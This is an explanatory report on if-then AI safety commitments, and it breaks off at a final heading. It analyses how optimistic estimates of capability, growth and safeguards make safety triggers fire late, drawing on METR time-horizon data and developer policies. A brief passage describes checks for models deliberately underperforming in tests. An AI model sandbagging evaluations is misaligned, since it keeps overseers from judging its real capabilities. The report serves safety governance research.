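# Optimistic Forecasters and Late Triggers in If-Then AI Safety Commitments

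## What if-then safety commitments are and which estimates they rest on

An if-then safety commitment is a promise or rule that stated safeguards will be in place if an artificial intelligence (AI) system reaches a stated level of capability or risk. AI companies began to publish such commitments in 2023 as voluntary policies, and laws in the European Union and California now refer to them. The level in the "if" part is the threshold, which some authors call a tripwire. The safeguards in the "then" part range from tighter security and misuse filters to restricted release or a pause in development. A person, team or organisation has to estimate whether a system has crossed its threshold, because this cannot be measured directly. If the estimate is too optimistic, the safeguards arrive late.

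### One commitment, from "if" to "then"

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments, worked through one in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. It concerns a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Someone with the right training can make some of these weapons on a modest budget, without especially hard-to-get materials, and might be able to coach a novice remotely. Few people have that training, and fewer still want to use it this way. A model that gave any user the same knowledge would remove the protection this scarcity provides.

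Karnofsky set the threshold at the point where the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. His notes describe an actor with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and define a substantial chance as, for example, more than 10 percent.

If a model can do this, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Security matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice probably means pausing development when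 warning signs appear.

Evaluators cannot test for this threshold directly, because the ideal experiment would involve telling two groups of novices to build and release the weapon, one with the model and the other with only search engines and textbooks, and comparing how often they succeeded. Instead, evaluators can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play a future model over a chat channel, to learn at which steps novices need help. The cheapest substitutes, and in 2024 the most common, were sets of questions about chemistry and biology. A model that does badly on such questions is unlikely to be a useful adviser, but one that does well may or may not be, so these tests stop being informative as models improve.

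For that stage, Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. He argued that if a model passes, its developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability, and act on that assumption.

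Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a commitment close to Karnofsky's example. Its threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The safeguards include classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls, security for the weights and a continuing search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. The policy does not quantify "significantly". Karnofsky had found the same vagueness in the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" in an early OpenAI framework. Estimators who apply such phrases have a good deal of discretion.

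### Why people who disagreed could accept it

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the general case for these policies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals, hoped to win over both people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted measures such as a moratorium, and people who thought it was too early to worry. Under an if-then rule, development halts if tests find dangerous capabilities and continues if they do not, so neither group has to persuade the other about when those capabilities will arrive. The worried group expects the rule to bring in strong safeguards soon, while the other expects it to require little beyond the tests.

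METR added the condition that the evaluations must be sufficiently accurate. This condition matters a great deal because the two camps agree on what to do, but their disagreement about timing returns as soon as somebody has to judge whether a particular model has reached the threshold.

An if-then commitment also lets a developer whose models are far from the threshold put off most of the expense and disruption of strong safeguards, though the developer still has to plan. Strong safeguards can get in the way of useful work because the abilities that help with weapons will probably come alongside abilities that help with medical research. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky imagined a company that expects the dangerous capability in N years and works backwards to decide how many people to put on security and jailbreak resistance now.

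Deferring safeguards is hard to reconcile with Karnofsky's own criteria for choosing thresholds. He argued that if a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks even somewhat plausible, with no clear need for an if-then commitment. Such commitments are meant for safeguards that are very expensive, or that need long preparation and perhaps new inventions. They are also meant for very large threats, which he described as a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a trigger that fires on the day the threshold is crossed is a year late, so someone has to predict the crossing in advance.

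### How the form spread

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's text. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the policy's core as a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks by mid-2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. Karnofsky's primer followed that September and used the name "if-then commitments", which he credited to an earlier paper.

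If-then commitments are now standard among leading developers. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that had published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and called if-then commitments a key part of these frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the 12 companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Other companies did less; IBM, for example, summarised its existing governance practices but did not publish a framework for severe risks, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

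The actions that if-then commitments require vary widely. At Meta, a "high" risk rating means the company will not release the model. At NVIDIA, a model with the highest of five risk scores needs a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee. Several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

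Lawmakers have built on the frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. However, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept.

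### The four estimates

Stelling and colleagues describe a well-built commitment as a pair of indicators, one for the level of risk and one for the strength of the safeguards. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching threshold, and the developer should be able to show by modelling that the remaining risk is then tolerable. Doing this in time requires estimates of how capable the model is now, how fast capability will grow, how much harm the capability would do, and how soon and how well the safeguards will work.

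Tests give evidence about present capability, but a model that looks harmless in a test may do much better with different prompts, further training or extra tools. Evaluators therefore try to draw out a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Tests can also overstate capability when a model has memorised similar tasks from its training data and cannot solve new ones.

Growth in capabilities matters because models keep improving while people test them and build safeguards. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a margin for further growth. When it revised the policy a year later, Anthropic reported that in one domain it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish that margin. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal at the time. The revision also lengthened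 the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed testing, but a longer interval leaves more growth to predict.

How much harm a capability would do also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. For example, tight control of DNA synthesis might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with an expert adviser. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), companies that set thresholds seemed to consider mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict.

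An estimate about safeguards has to cover both when they will be ready and how well they will work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by the target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* give 6 October 2026 as the date of completion, almost three months early. This was only one goal, and Anthropic had described it as ambitious but achievable. In 2024 Karnofsky saw no guarantee that the larger problem of getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably would be solved on any particular timetable.

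### Which errors make a trigger late

In this report, optimistic bias means systematically underestimating the danger from AI, expecting it later than it will come, or overestimating the safeguards against it. It does not mean enthusiasm about AI.

| Estimate | Error that makes safeguards late | Error that makes safeguards early |
|---|---|---|
| Present capability | Taking a weak test result for the model's best | Taking memorised answers for real ability |
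| Growth | Expecting slower progress than occurs | Expecting faster progress than occurs |
| Harm | Underrating its likelihood or severity | Overrating its likelihood or severity |
| Safeguards | Expecting them too soon, or trusting them too much | Expecting them to take longer or work less well than they do |

A sceptic who thinks AI progress is about to stall and an engineer who trusts a new misuse filter too much both make the trigger late, though they may have opposite opinions of the technology. Someone who overestimates AI progress makes it early. One person can also make errors that partly offset each other, since they might expect very powerful models within two years and also expect them to be easy to secure. Whether the safeguards then come late depends on which error is larger. Early triggers cause problems too, and METR was already worried in 2023 about evaluations that constantly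 raise false alarms.

### Capability, forecasts and risk

Companies can define a threshold by measured capability, forecast capability or estimated risk, and their choice affects which estimates are still unsettled when they have to decide.

Magic, a startup that builds coding models, ties its commitment to scores on capability benchmarks. If a model passes them, the company has to test for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards, or halt development. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was looser. It let the company deploy or store a model if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. With capability thresholds like these, a company estimates harm mainly when it writes the policy, and the debate at the time of the decision is mostly about what the model can do.

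In its first framework, OpenAI undertook to harden its security if its models reached, or "are forecasted to reach", a high level of risk, so that the protection would be ready when the risk arrived. Anthropic's 2026 threshold for AI that automates AI research can also rest on a forecast. One way to cross it is for the company to "observe or expect" AI capabilities advancing at double the earlier rate, with automation a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold effective increase in scale, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). A forecast threshold gives a company time to build safeguards, but its accuracy depends on the estimate of growth.

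A threshold on estimated risk is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketched a rule that a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Bengio and colleagues note that safety frameworks typically contain no such figures. Anthropic has gone part of the way, since its current policy requires it to analyse the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment (models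 acting on goals their developers did not intend) is low.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they refer directly to the harm that society cares about. They are also much harder to apply. An estimate of remaining risk depends on the estimates of capability, harm and safeguards, and a company that wants to go ahead has an incentive to produce a low one. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an expert survey with 166 respondents, found general agreement that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below such thresholds. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. A company that follows this advice does much of its arguing about harm before a model is ready for release.

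## How a biased estimate turns into months of delay

The estimates of present capability, growth and safeguard readiness combine into a short formula for lateness, the time between a capability crossing its threshold and the safeguards being in force. The formula leaves out harm because a developer with capability thresholds estimates harm mainly when choosing them. It simplifies a lot, but it gives a rough idea of how many months of delay each error adds and how that delay changes when AI progress speeds up.

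### The formula

Suppose capability is a single number that doubles every T months, and evaluators underestimate it by a factor of k. If k is 1.5, they see two-thirds of the true value. To allow for such errors, the developer sets a safety buffer B, and the trigger condition is met when the evaluators' estimate reaches the threshold divided by B, which is a quarter of the threshold if B is 4.

Capability takes two doublings to grow from a quarter of the threshold to the threshold, so an accurate reading would give two doublings of warning. A buffer of B adds log₂(B) doublings of warning, where log₂ of a number is how many doublings lead from 1 to that number. Underestimating capability by a factor of k removes log₂(k) doublings, because capability has to grow by a further factor of k before the reading reaches the trigger. The net shift is log₂(k/B) doublings, or T × log₂(k/B) months.

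Other delays do not depend on growth. The developer waits w months for the next scheduled test, spends d months on testing and deciding, and takes b months to build the safeguards. Together:

Lateness = T × log₂(k/B) + w + d + b

A negative result means that the safeguards are early.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Doubling time of capability | 7 or 3.6 months |
| k | Factor by which evaluators read capability too low | 1.5 |
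| B | Safety buffer | 4 |
| w | Wait for the next test | 2 months |
| d | Testing and decision | 1 month |
| b | Building the safeguards | 6 months |

The values of T are measured doubling times for the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. METR's long-run trend had it doubling about every 7 months, while *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months. The other values are illustrative. A wait of 2 months is the average if tests come every four months. One month for testing and deciding is plausible because a time horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

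With these values, log₂(k/B) is −1.415 and the fixed delays add up to 9 months. If T is 7 months, lateness is −9.9 + 9, so the safeguards are ready 0.9 months early. If T is 3.6 months and the developer has the same tests, buffer and staff, lateness is −5.1 + 9, so the safeguards are 3.9 months late.

### Why a buffer stops being enough

Setting lateness to zero and solving for B gives the buffer that would bring the safeguards in exactly on time:

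B = k × 2^((w + d + b)/T)

The developer needs a buffer of about 3.7 if capability doubles every 7 months and about 8.5 if it doubles every 3.6 months. A buffer of 4 is therefore slightly more than enough in the first case, but less than half of what the developer needs in the second.

| | T = 7 months | T = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Warning gained from a buffer of 4 | 14.0 months | 7.2 months |
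| Warning lost to a misreading of 1.5 | 4.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Growth during the 9 months of fixed delay | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold |
| Lateness | 0.9 months early | 3.9 months late |
| Capability when safeguards are ready | 0.9 × threshold | 2.1 × threshold |
| Buffer needed | 3.7 | 8.5 |

When capability grows faster, underestimating it by a fixed factor causes a shorter delay, because capability grows by that factor sooner. But capability also doubles more times during the fixed delays. In the faster case, the safeguards would still be 1.8 months late if evaluators removed their bias completely, and 0.9 months late if they kept the bias but tested continuously and decided at once. Having the safeguards ready on time would require both changes, faster building, or a larger buffer.

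Real buffers have had a similar structure. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in technique. Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase. A model just below the trigger could grow fourfold before the next test and still be short of the threshold by a factor of 1.5 (6/4). That left some room for testing while training continued, but little for building anything. Anthropic covered the building time by promising to pause, since capability would not grow during those b months. Without such a promise, a buffer has to cover the building time as well.

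How long a sixfold buffer lasts depends on the growth rate. At ninefold growth a year, which Anthropic's 2026 policy gives as an example of a normal pace, it lasts 9.8 months, and at double that pace it lasts 4.9. In November 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discussed an investigation by METR, where Cotra works, which found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. A buffer set as a fixed ratio before that acceleration would last roughly half as many months after it.

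A developer could set the buffer in months instead of as a ratio. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions both conventions. A nine-month buffer corresponds to a factor of 2.4 when T is 7 months and 5.7 when T is 3.6 months, so it adjusts for faster growth, but only if somebody notices that T has fallen and lowers the trigger. A buffer in months also requires a forecast, which a ratio does not.

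In the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, Google aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. It would use tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within one such interval of a critical capability level. Because this margin was no larger than the interval between tests, a model that narrowly failed one round could be at the critical level by the next. If safeguards weren't ready, Google would pause development or deployment, or add measures such as more precise tests.

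Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) no longer gives a number. It uses "alert thresholds" meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google may test more often, or move these thresholds, if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate. Testing more often shortens only w. In the example with T at 3.6, cutting the wait from two months to zero still leaves the safeguards 1.9 months late. Google may also update an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, but an evaluator who underestimates capability is also likely to mistake a real alarm for a false one. Updating the threshold would then shrink the buffer meant to absorb that error.

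### A wrong forecast with perfect tests

Safeguards can be very late even when nobody misreads a test. Suppose a threshold is three doublings away, the safeguards take 15 months to build, and a planner assumes that the doubling time, T, is 7 months. The planner expects the crossing in month 21, starts work in month 6 and finishes on schedule. If T is really 3.6 months, capability crosses the threshold in month 10.8, and the safeguards are 10.2 months late.

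If a planner aims to finish exactly on time, the building time doesn't affect how late they finish. The delay is the number of doublings remaining multiplied by the error in the doubling time T, which here is 3 × (7 − 3.6) = 10.2 months. The same error in T therefore causes a longer delay when the threshold is further away, which is also when a company has most reason to think it can wait.

The planner in this example could have noticed the faster growth before month 6, since 1.7 doublings had already occurred instead of the expected 0.9. Starting work on the safeguards on the first day would have helped, but they would still have been 4.2 months late. Only a shorter building time or slower AI development could have closed the remaining gap.

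Cotra's forecast for 2026, recounted that March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), shows how quickly a long-run trend can look too slow. In January, the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours, to allow for faster recent growth. A few weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only two and a half months after the previous leader.

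The estimated doubling time also depends on how evaluators measure it. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over three doublings, that difference adds up to more than three months.

### Bias and noise

The factor k stands for bias, an error in the same direction every time. Tests also have noise, which makes some readings too high and others too low. Averaging many readings reduces noise but not bias, so a company can repeat a test until the result is very precise and still be late.

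Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model in which the biased estimate and the delay have the same source. Their evaluator runs tests of increasing severity and reports the highest level of danger detected. They assume a system always fails tests above its true level, so the reported level can never be too high, but it is too low whenever the tests near the true level miss the danger. Under these assumptions, even an evaluator who doesn't want to play down the danger has an optimistic bias.

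The size of the bias depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r. If r is the same at every level, the chance that the report falls short of the truth by x or more is e^(−rx), and the average shortfall is 1/r. Measured in doublings, an r of about 1.7 gives an average shortfall of 0.59 doublings, equivalent to the k of 1.5 in the worked example. The shortfall varies a good deal around this average, and there is an 18% chance that the tests have still not detected a crossing one doubling after it happened.

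Some evidence on k comes from METR's time horizon data. METR timed skilled people on its tasks and generally estimated each task's length from their successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), also accounted for failed attempts, which raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47%. If that correction is right, the original readings were too low by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, which means a delay of one to two months when T is 3.6. However, METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about the context than professionals doing the same work in their jobs. This would make the models look better than they are.

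The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler could test, much less than the time horizons did. A constant bias would produce this pattern, because multiplying every reading by the same number moves the whole curve up or down without making it steeper. METR's data may therefore be more useful for estimating T than for judging whether a particular model has crossed a line. However, the doubling time could change if METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

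A decision rule can turn unbiased noise in test results into a bias toward responding too early or too late. If a company runs five independent tests, each with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and responds to any alarm, it has a 41% chance of responding to at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9⁵). If it instead requires three passes in a row, and a model has even odds of passing each time, the trigger has only a 12.5% chance of firing after three tests (0.5³). If the model stayed at that level, the company would need 14 tests on average to see three consecutive passes. In practice, growing capability would shorten the wait, but the rule would still delay the trigger. These figures assume independent errors, and repeating the tests has much less effect if they all share a flaw.

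Current measurements are noisy enough for this to matter. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of growth at the recent rate. Someone who wanted to see little progress could cite the low end, which is barely above the previous model's five hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally either, but still concluded that the January forecast had been too conservative.

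Proposals to detect an acceleration of AI progress face the same trade-off. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) treats AI that triples the pace of a company's software progress as the danger, and proposes a warning when the pace has doubled. The warning requires three years' worth of progress at the 2020–23 pace within 18 months, a window chosen to rule out a fluke. If the pace jumped straight from normal to triple, the warning would take nine months to appear. Davidson would accept one year's worth of progress in six months if AI is very likely the cause, which would cut the delay to three months. Because a sudden jump could make even this warning come too late, Davidson adds a separate test of whether AI can carry out research tasks by itself.

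*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests a threshold at five times the baseline rate of improvement, measured over at least three months. The minimum interval prevents two releases a few weeks apart from looking like a surge. But if capability normally doubles every 7 months, a fivefold rate means doubling every 1.4 months, so capability would double more than twice during the three-month wait. A company that releases models every few weeks might never meet the condition if each model were compared only with its immediate predecessor, so the proposal lets evaluators compare a new model with an older one.

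### Jumps, missing scales and early starts

The formula assumes smooth growth, but new models arrive in steps. With a buffer of 4 and a misreading of 1.5, a model more than 2.7 times (4/1.5) as capable as its predecessor can exceed the threshold when its predecessor was just below the trigger. The buffer then provides no lead time, so the safeguards are seven months late even if testing starts immediately. The two Claude models went from about five hours to about 12, a factor of 2.4, though that figure is very uncertain. In a related criticism of Google's approach, Stelling and colleagues argued that the timing of tests should not depend on noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for safeguards to catch up.

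A more basic difficulty is that "four times below the threshold" means nothing unless capability has a scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no scale exists on which each step always represents the same improvement. A small gain on a benchmark might be a large gain in real ability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, scores can show which of two models is better, but not how many doublings separate them. Time horizons are an attempt at a scale for software tasks, but no comparable number exists for how "significantly" a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Developers can instead add a lower threshold, described in words. Google's 2026 framework does this with "tracked capability levels", and Anthropic's policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible for automated research. Lower thresholds give some warning, but nobody can say how many months.

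T also varies by field. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. A doubling time of 3.6 months for software may be too short for biology. But T could keep falling if AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, three doublings would take 9.8 months instead of 10.8.

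Finally, a developer can start building before the trigger fires. If half the work is done by then, b falls from 6 months to 3, and the safeguards in the faster example are 0.9 months late instead of 3.9. Google says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level where appropriate, but that it may decide which ones to use only once the model reaches that level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be needed. Any design work left until then adds to b.

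## Why tests show a dangerous capability after it exists

Evaluation lag is the part of lateness that arises because a capability exists for some time before a test shows it. In the formula for lateness, it is the sum of the wait for the next test (w), the time for testing and deciding (d), and the time capability takes to grow enough to make up for what the evaluators miss (T × log₂(k)). With the values in the worked example and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the lag is 5.1 months (2 + 1 + 2.1), nearly as long as the six months allowed for building the safeguards.

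The lag starts during training. A model gains abilities gradually, and nobody can record the day it first becomes able to do something dangerous.

### Internal use and the wait for a test

Developers can use a new model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) requires the company to report on such a model if it decides the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Any model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changes its risk assessment.

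Those 30 days begin when Anthropic makes the decision, which may be some time after its staff start using the model. Anthropic may well have tested the model by then, since the rule only covers publication. Outsiders learn of the capability later and may not see much of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

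Anthropic has changed its testing schedule twice:

| Version | Date | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or three months of improvements made after training |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests after a fourfold increase, or six months of such improvements |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | As in 2.0 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a discussion of each new public model that is significantly more capable |

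Version 3.0 sets dates for reports but lets the company decide when to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was more specific. Staff first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through full testing. If it was not, they did not have to test further.

Like the other fixed delays, a six-month interval between tests allows more growth when progress speeds up. Growth over six months is 1.8-fold at a doubling time of 7 months and 3.2-fold at 3.6 months. To keep growth between tests at 1.8-fold at the faster pace, a company would have to test about every three months, the interval Anthropic started with in 2023.

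The formula shows roughly when it is worth testing less often but more thoroughly, as Anthropic chose to do in 2024. Lengthening the interval between tests from three months to six adds 1.5 months to the average wait. At a doubling time of 7 months, better tests offset the longer wait if they reduce the underestimate k from 1.5 to 1.29. At 3.6 months, they have to reduce it to 1.12, which means they must be nearly accurate.

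### Short testing windows and weak elicitation

Once a test is due, evaluators may have very little time. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A company that cuts testing from two months to one week reduces d, but it will miss anything that takes longer than a week to find, which increases k. The lag can therefore grow even though the test result arrives sooner.

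Outside testers also have limited staff. METR warns that it may publish a model's time horizon some time after release, or skip the model.

A test result also depends on how much effort the evaluators put into elicitation. Anthropic's 2023 policy set this effort at 1% of compute. The 2024 revision instead required evaluators to match the likely efforts of potential adversaries. This standard is closer to the actual danger but harder to verify, because someone has to guess how skilled and persistent those adversaries will be. If the guess is too low, the test will understate the model's capability.

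Models may also perform below their real ability in tests. Before GPT-5's release, METR used an automated review of the model's reasoning to look for deliberate underperformance and concluded that it was unlikely. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable further work.

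### Improvements made after the test

Even a thorough test covers only the model as it was when it was tested. The developer or its users can later improve the model without retraining it from scratch, using what researchers call post-training enhancements.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed these techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They covered tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. To compare the techniques, they estimated each one's "compute-equivalent gain", which is how many times more training compute would have given the same improvement on a benchmark. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much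 as the original training.

Anthropic's safety buffer at the time was sixfold. A single technique that gave a fivefold gain would have used up nearly all of it, and a twentyfold gain would have put a model well past the threshold without a new training run. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an example, a fivefold gain equals almost nine months of progress.

These numbers come from other people's published results on particular benchmarks, and the gains from several techniques may overlap. They also describe the models of 2023. Developers now train models to use tools and reason at length before release, so tests can already detect some capabilities that used to appear only later.

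Newer policies have not replaced the 2023 estimates with a better measure. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy counted post-training improvements in calendar time because the company did not yet have a metric for their effect. In the full assessment, evaluators had to judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances" in widely accessible enhancements. They therefore had to forecast ordinary improvements, and a surprising one could still push a model past the threshold before the next test.

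### METR's November 2026 update

METR's time horizons are the most detailed public record of how fast capability grows between tests and how quickly the tests become too easy for new models. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and time horizons were doubling about every 7 months. Most of METR's tasks took skilled people eight hours or less.

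The set of test tasks soon became too short. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A few weeks later, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded set as "nearly saturated", meaning the best models could do almost all of its tasks.

In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Besides the doubling time of 3.6 months, they reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks. If the best time horizon had kept doubling every 7 months from one hour in March 2025, it would have been about 7 hours in November 2026 and would not have reached 27 hours until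 the end of 2027. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

The faster rate has also lasted longer than some people expected. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, so the November update shows no slowdown yet.

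Measurement is getting harder partly because METR gauges a task's difficulty by timing people on it, and these human baselines take longer as tasks get longer. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. This is because timing people is expensive. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another LessWrong post, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At the current rate, models' time horizons would rise from 27 hours to 32 in less than a month. If someone commissioned those tasks today, models could probably do half of them before the human testers had finished.

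Near the top of the range, results also depend more on how analysts process them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake that had led METR to overestimate models' time horizons. Correcting it lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 20% change equals a little over a month of progress.

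Doubling a time horizon may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is a good reason to distrust a single doubling time for the whole period since 2019. But it explains little of the recent acceleration, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025. The easier range below 30 minutes would have made earlier progress look faster than it was.

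Open-ended work is harder still to measure, because no program can score it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's new tasks. In one, METR's researchers scored AI evaluations that models had designed and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain difficult to establish. Forecasters may therefore have no trend from which to calculate a doubling time for a threshold that depends on judgement, such as the ability to replace a researcher.

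Another of METR's measurements had already become unreliable. Its randomised trials measured how much AI speeds up software developers, but by early 2026 some developers were refusing to take part, or holding back tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to do that work without it. This left the trials with the work AI helped with least, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. This bias is optimistic in the sense used here, and it grew as the models improved.

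### When every model passes

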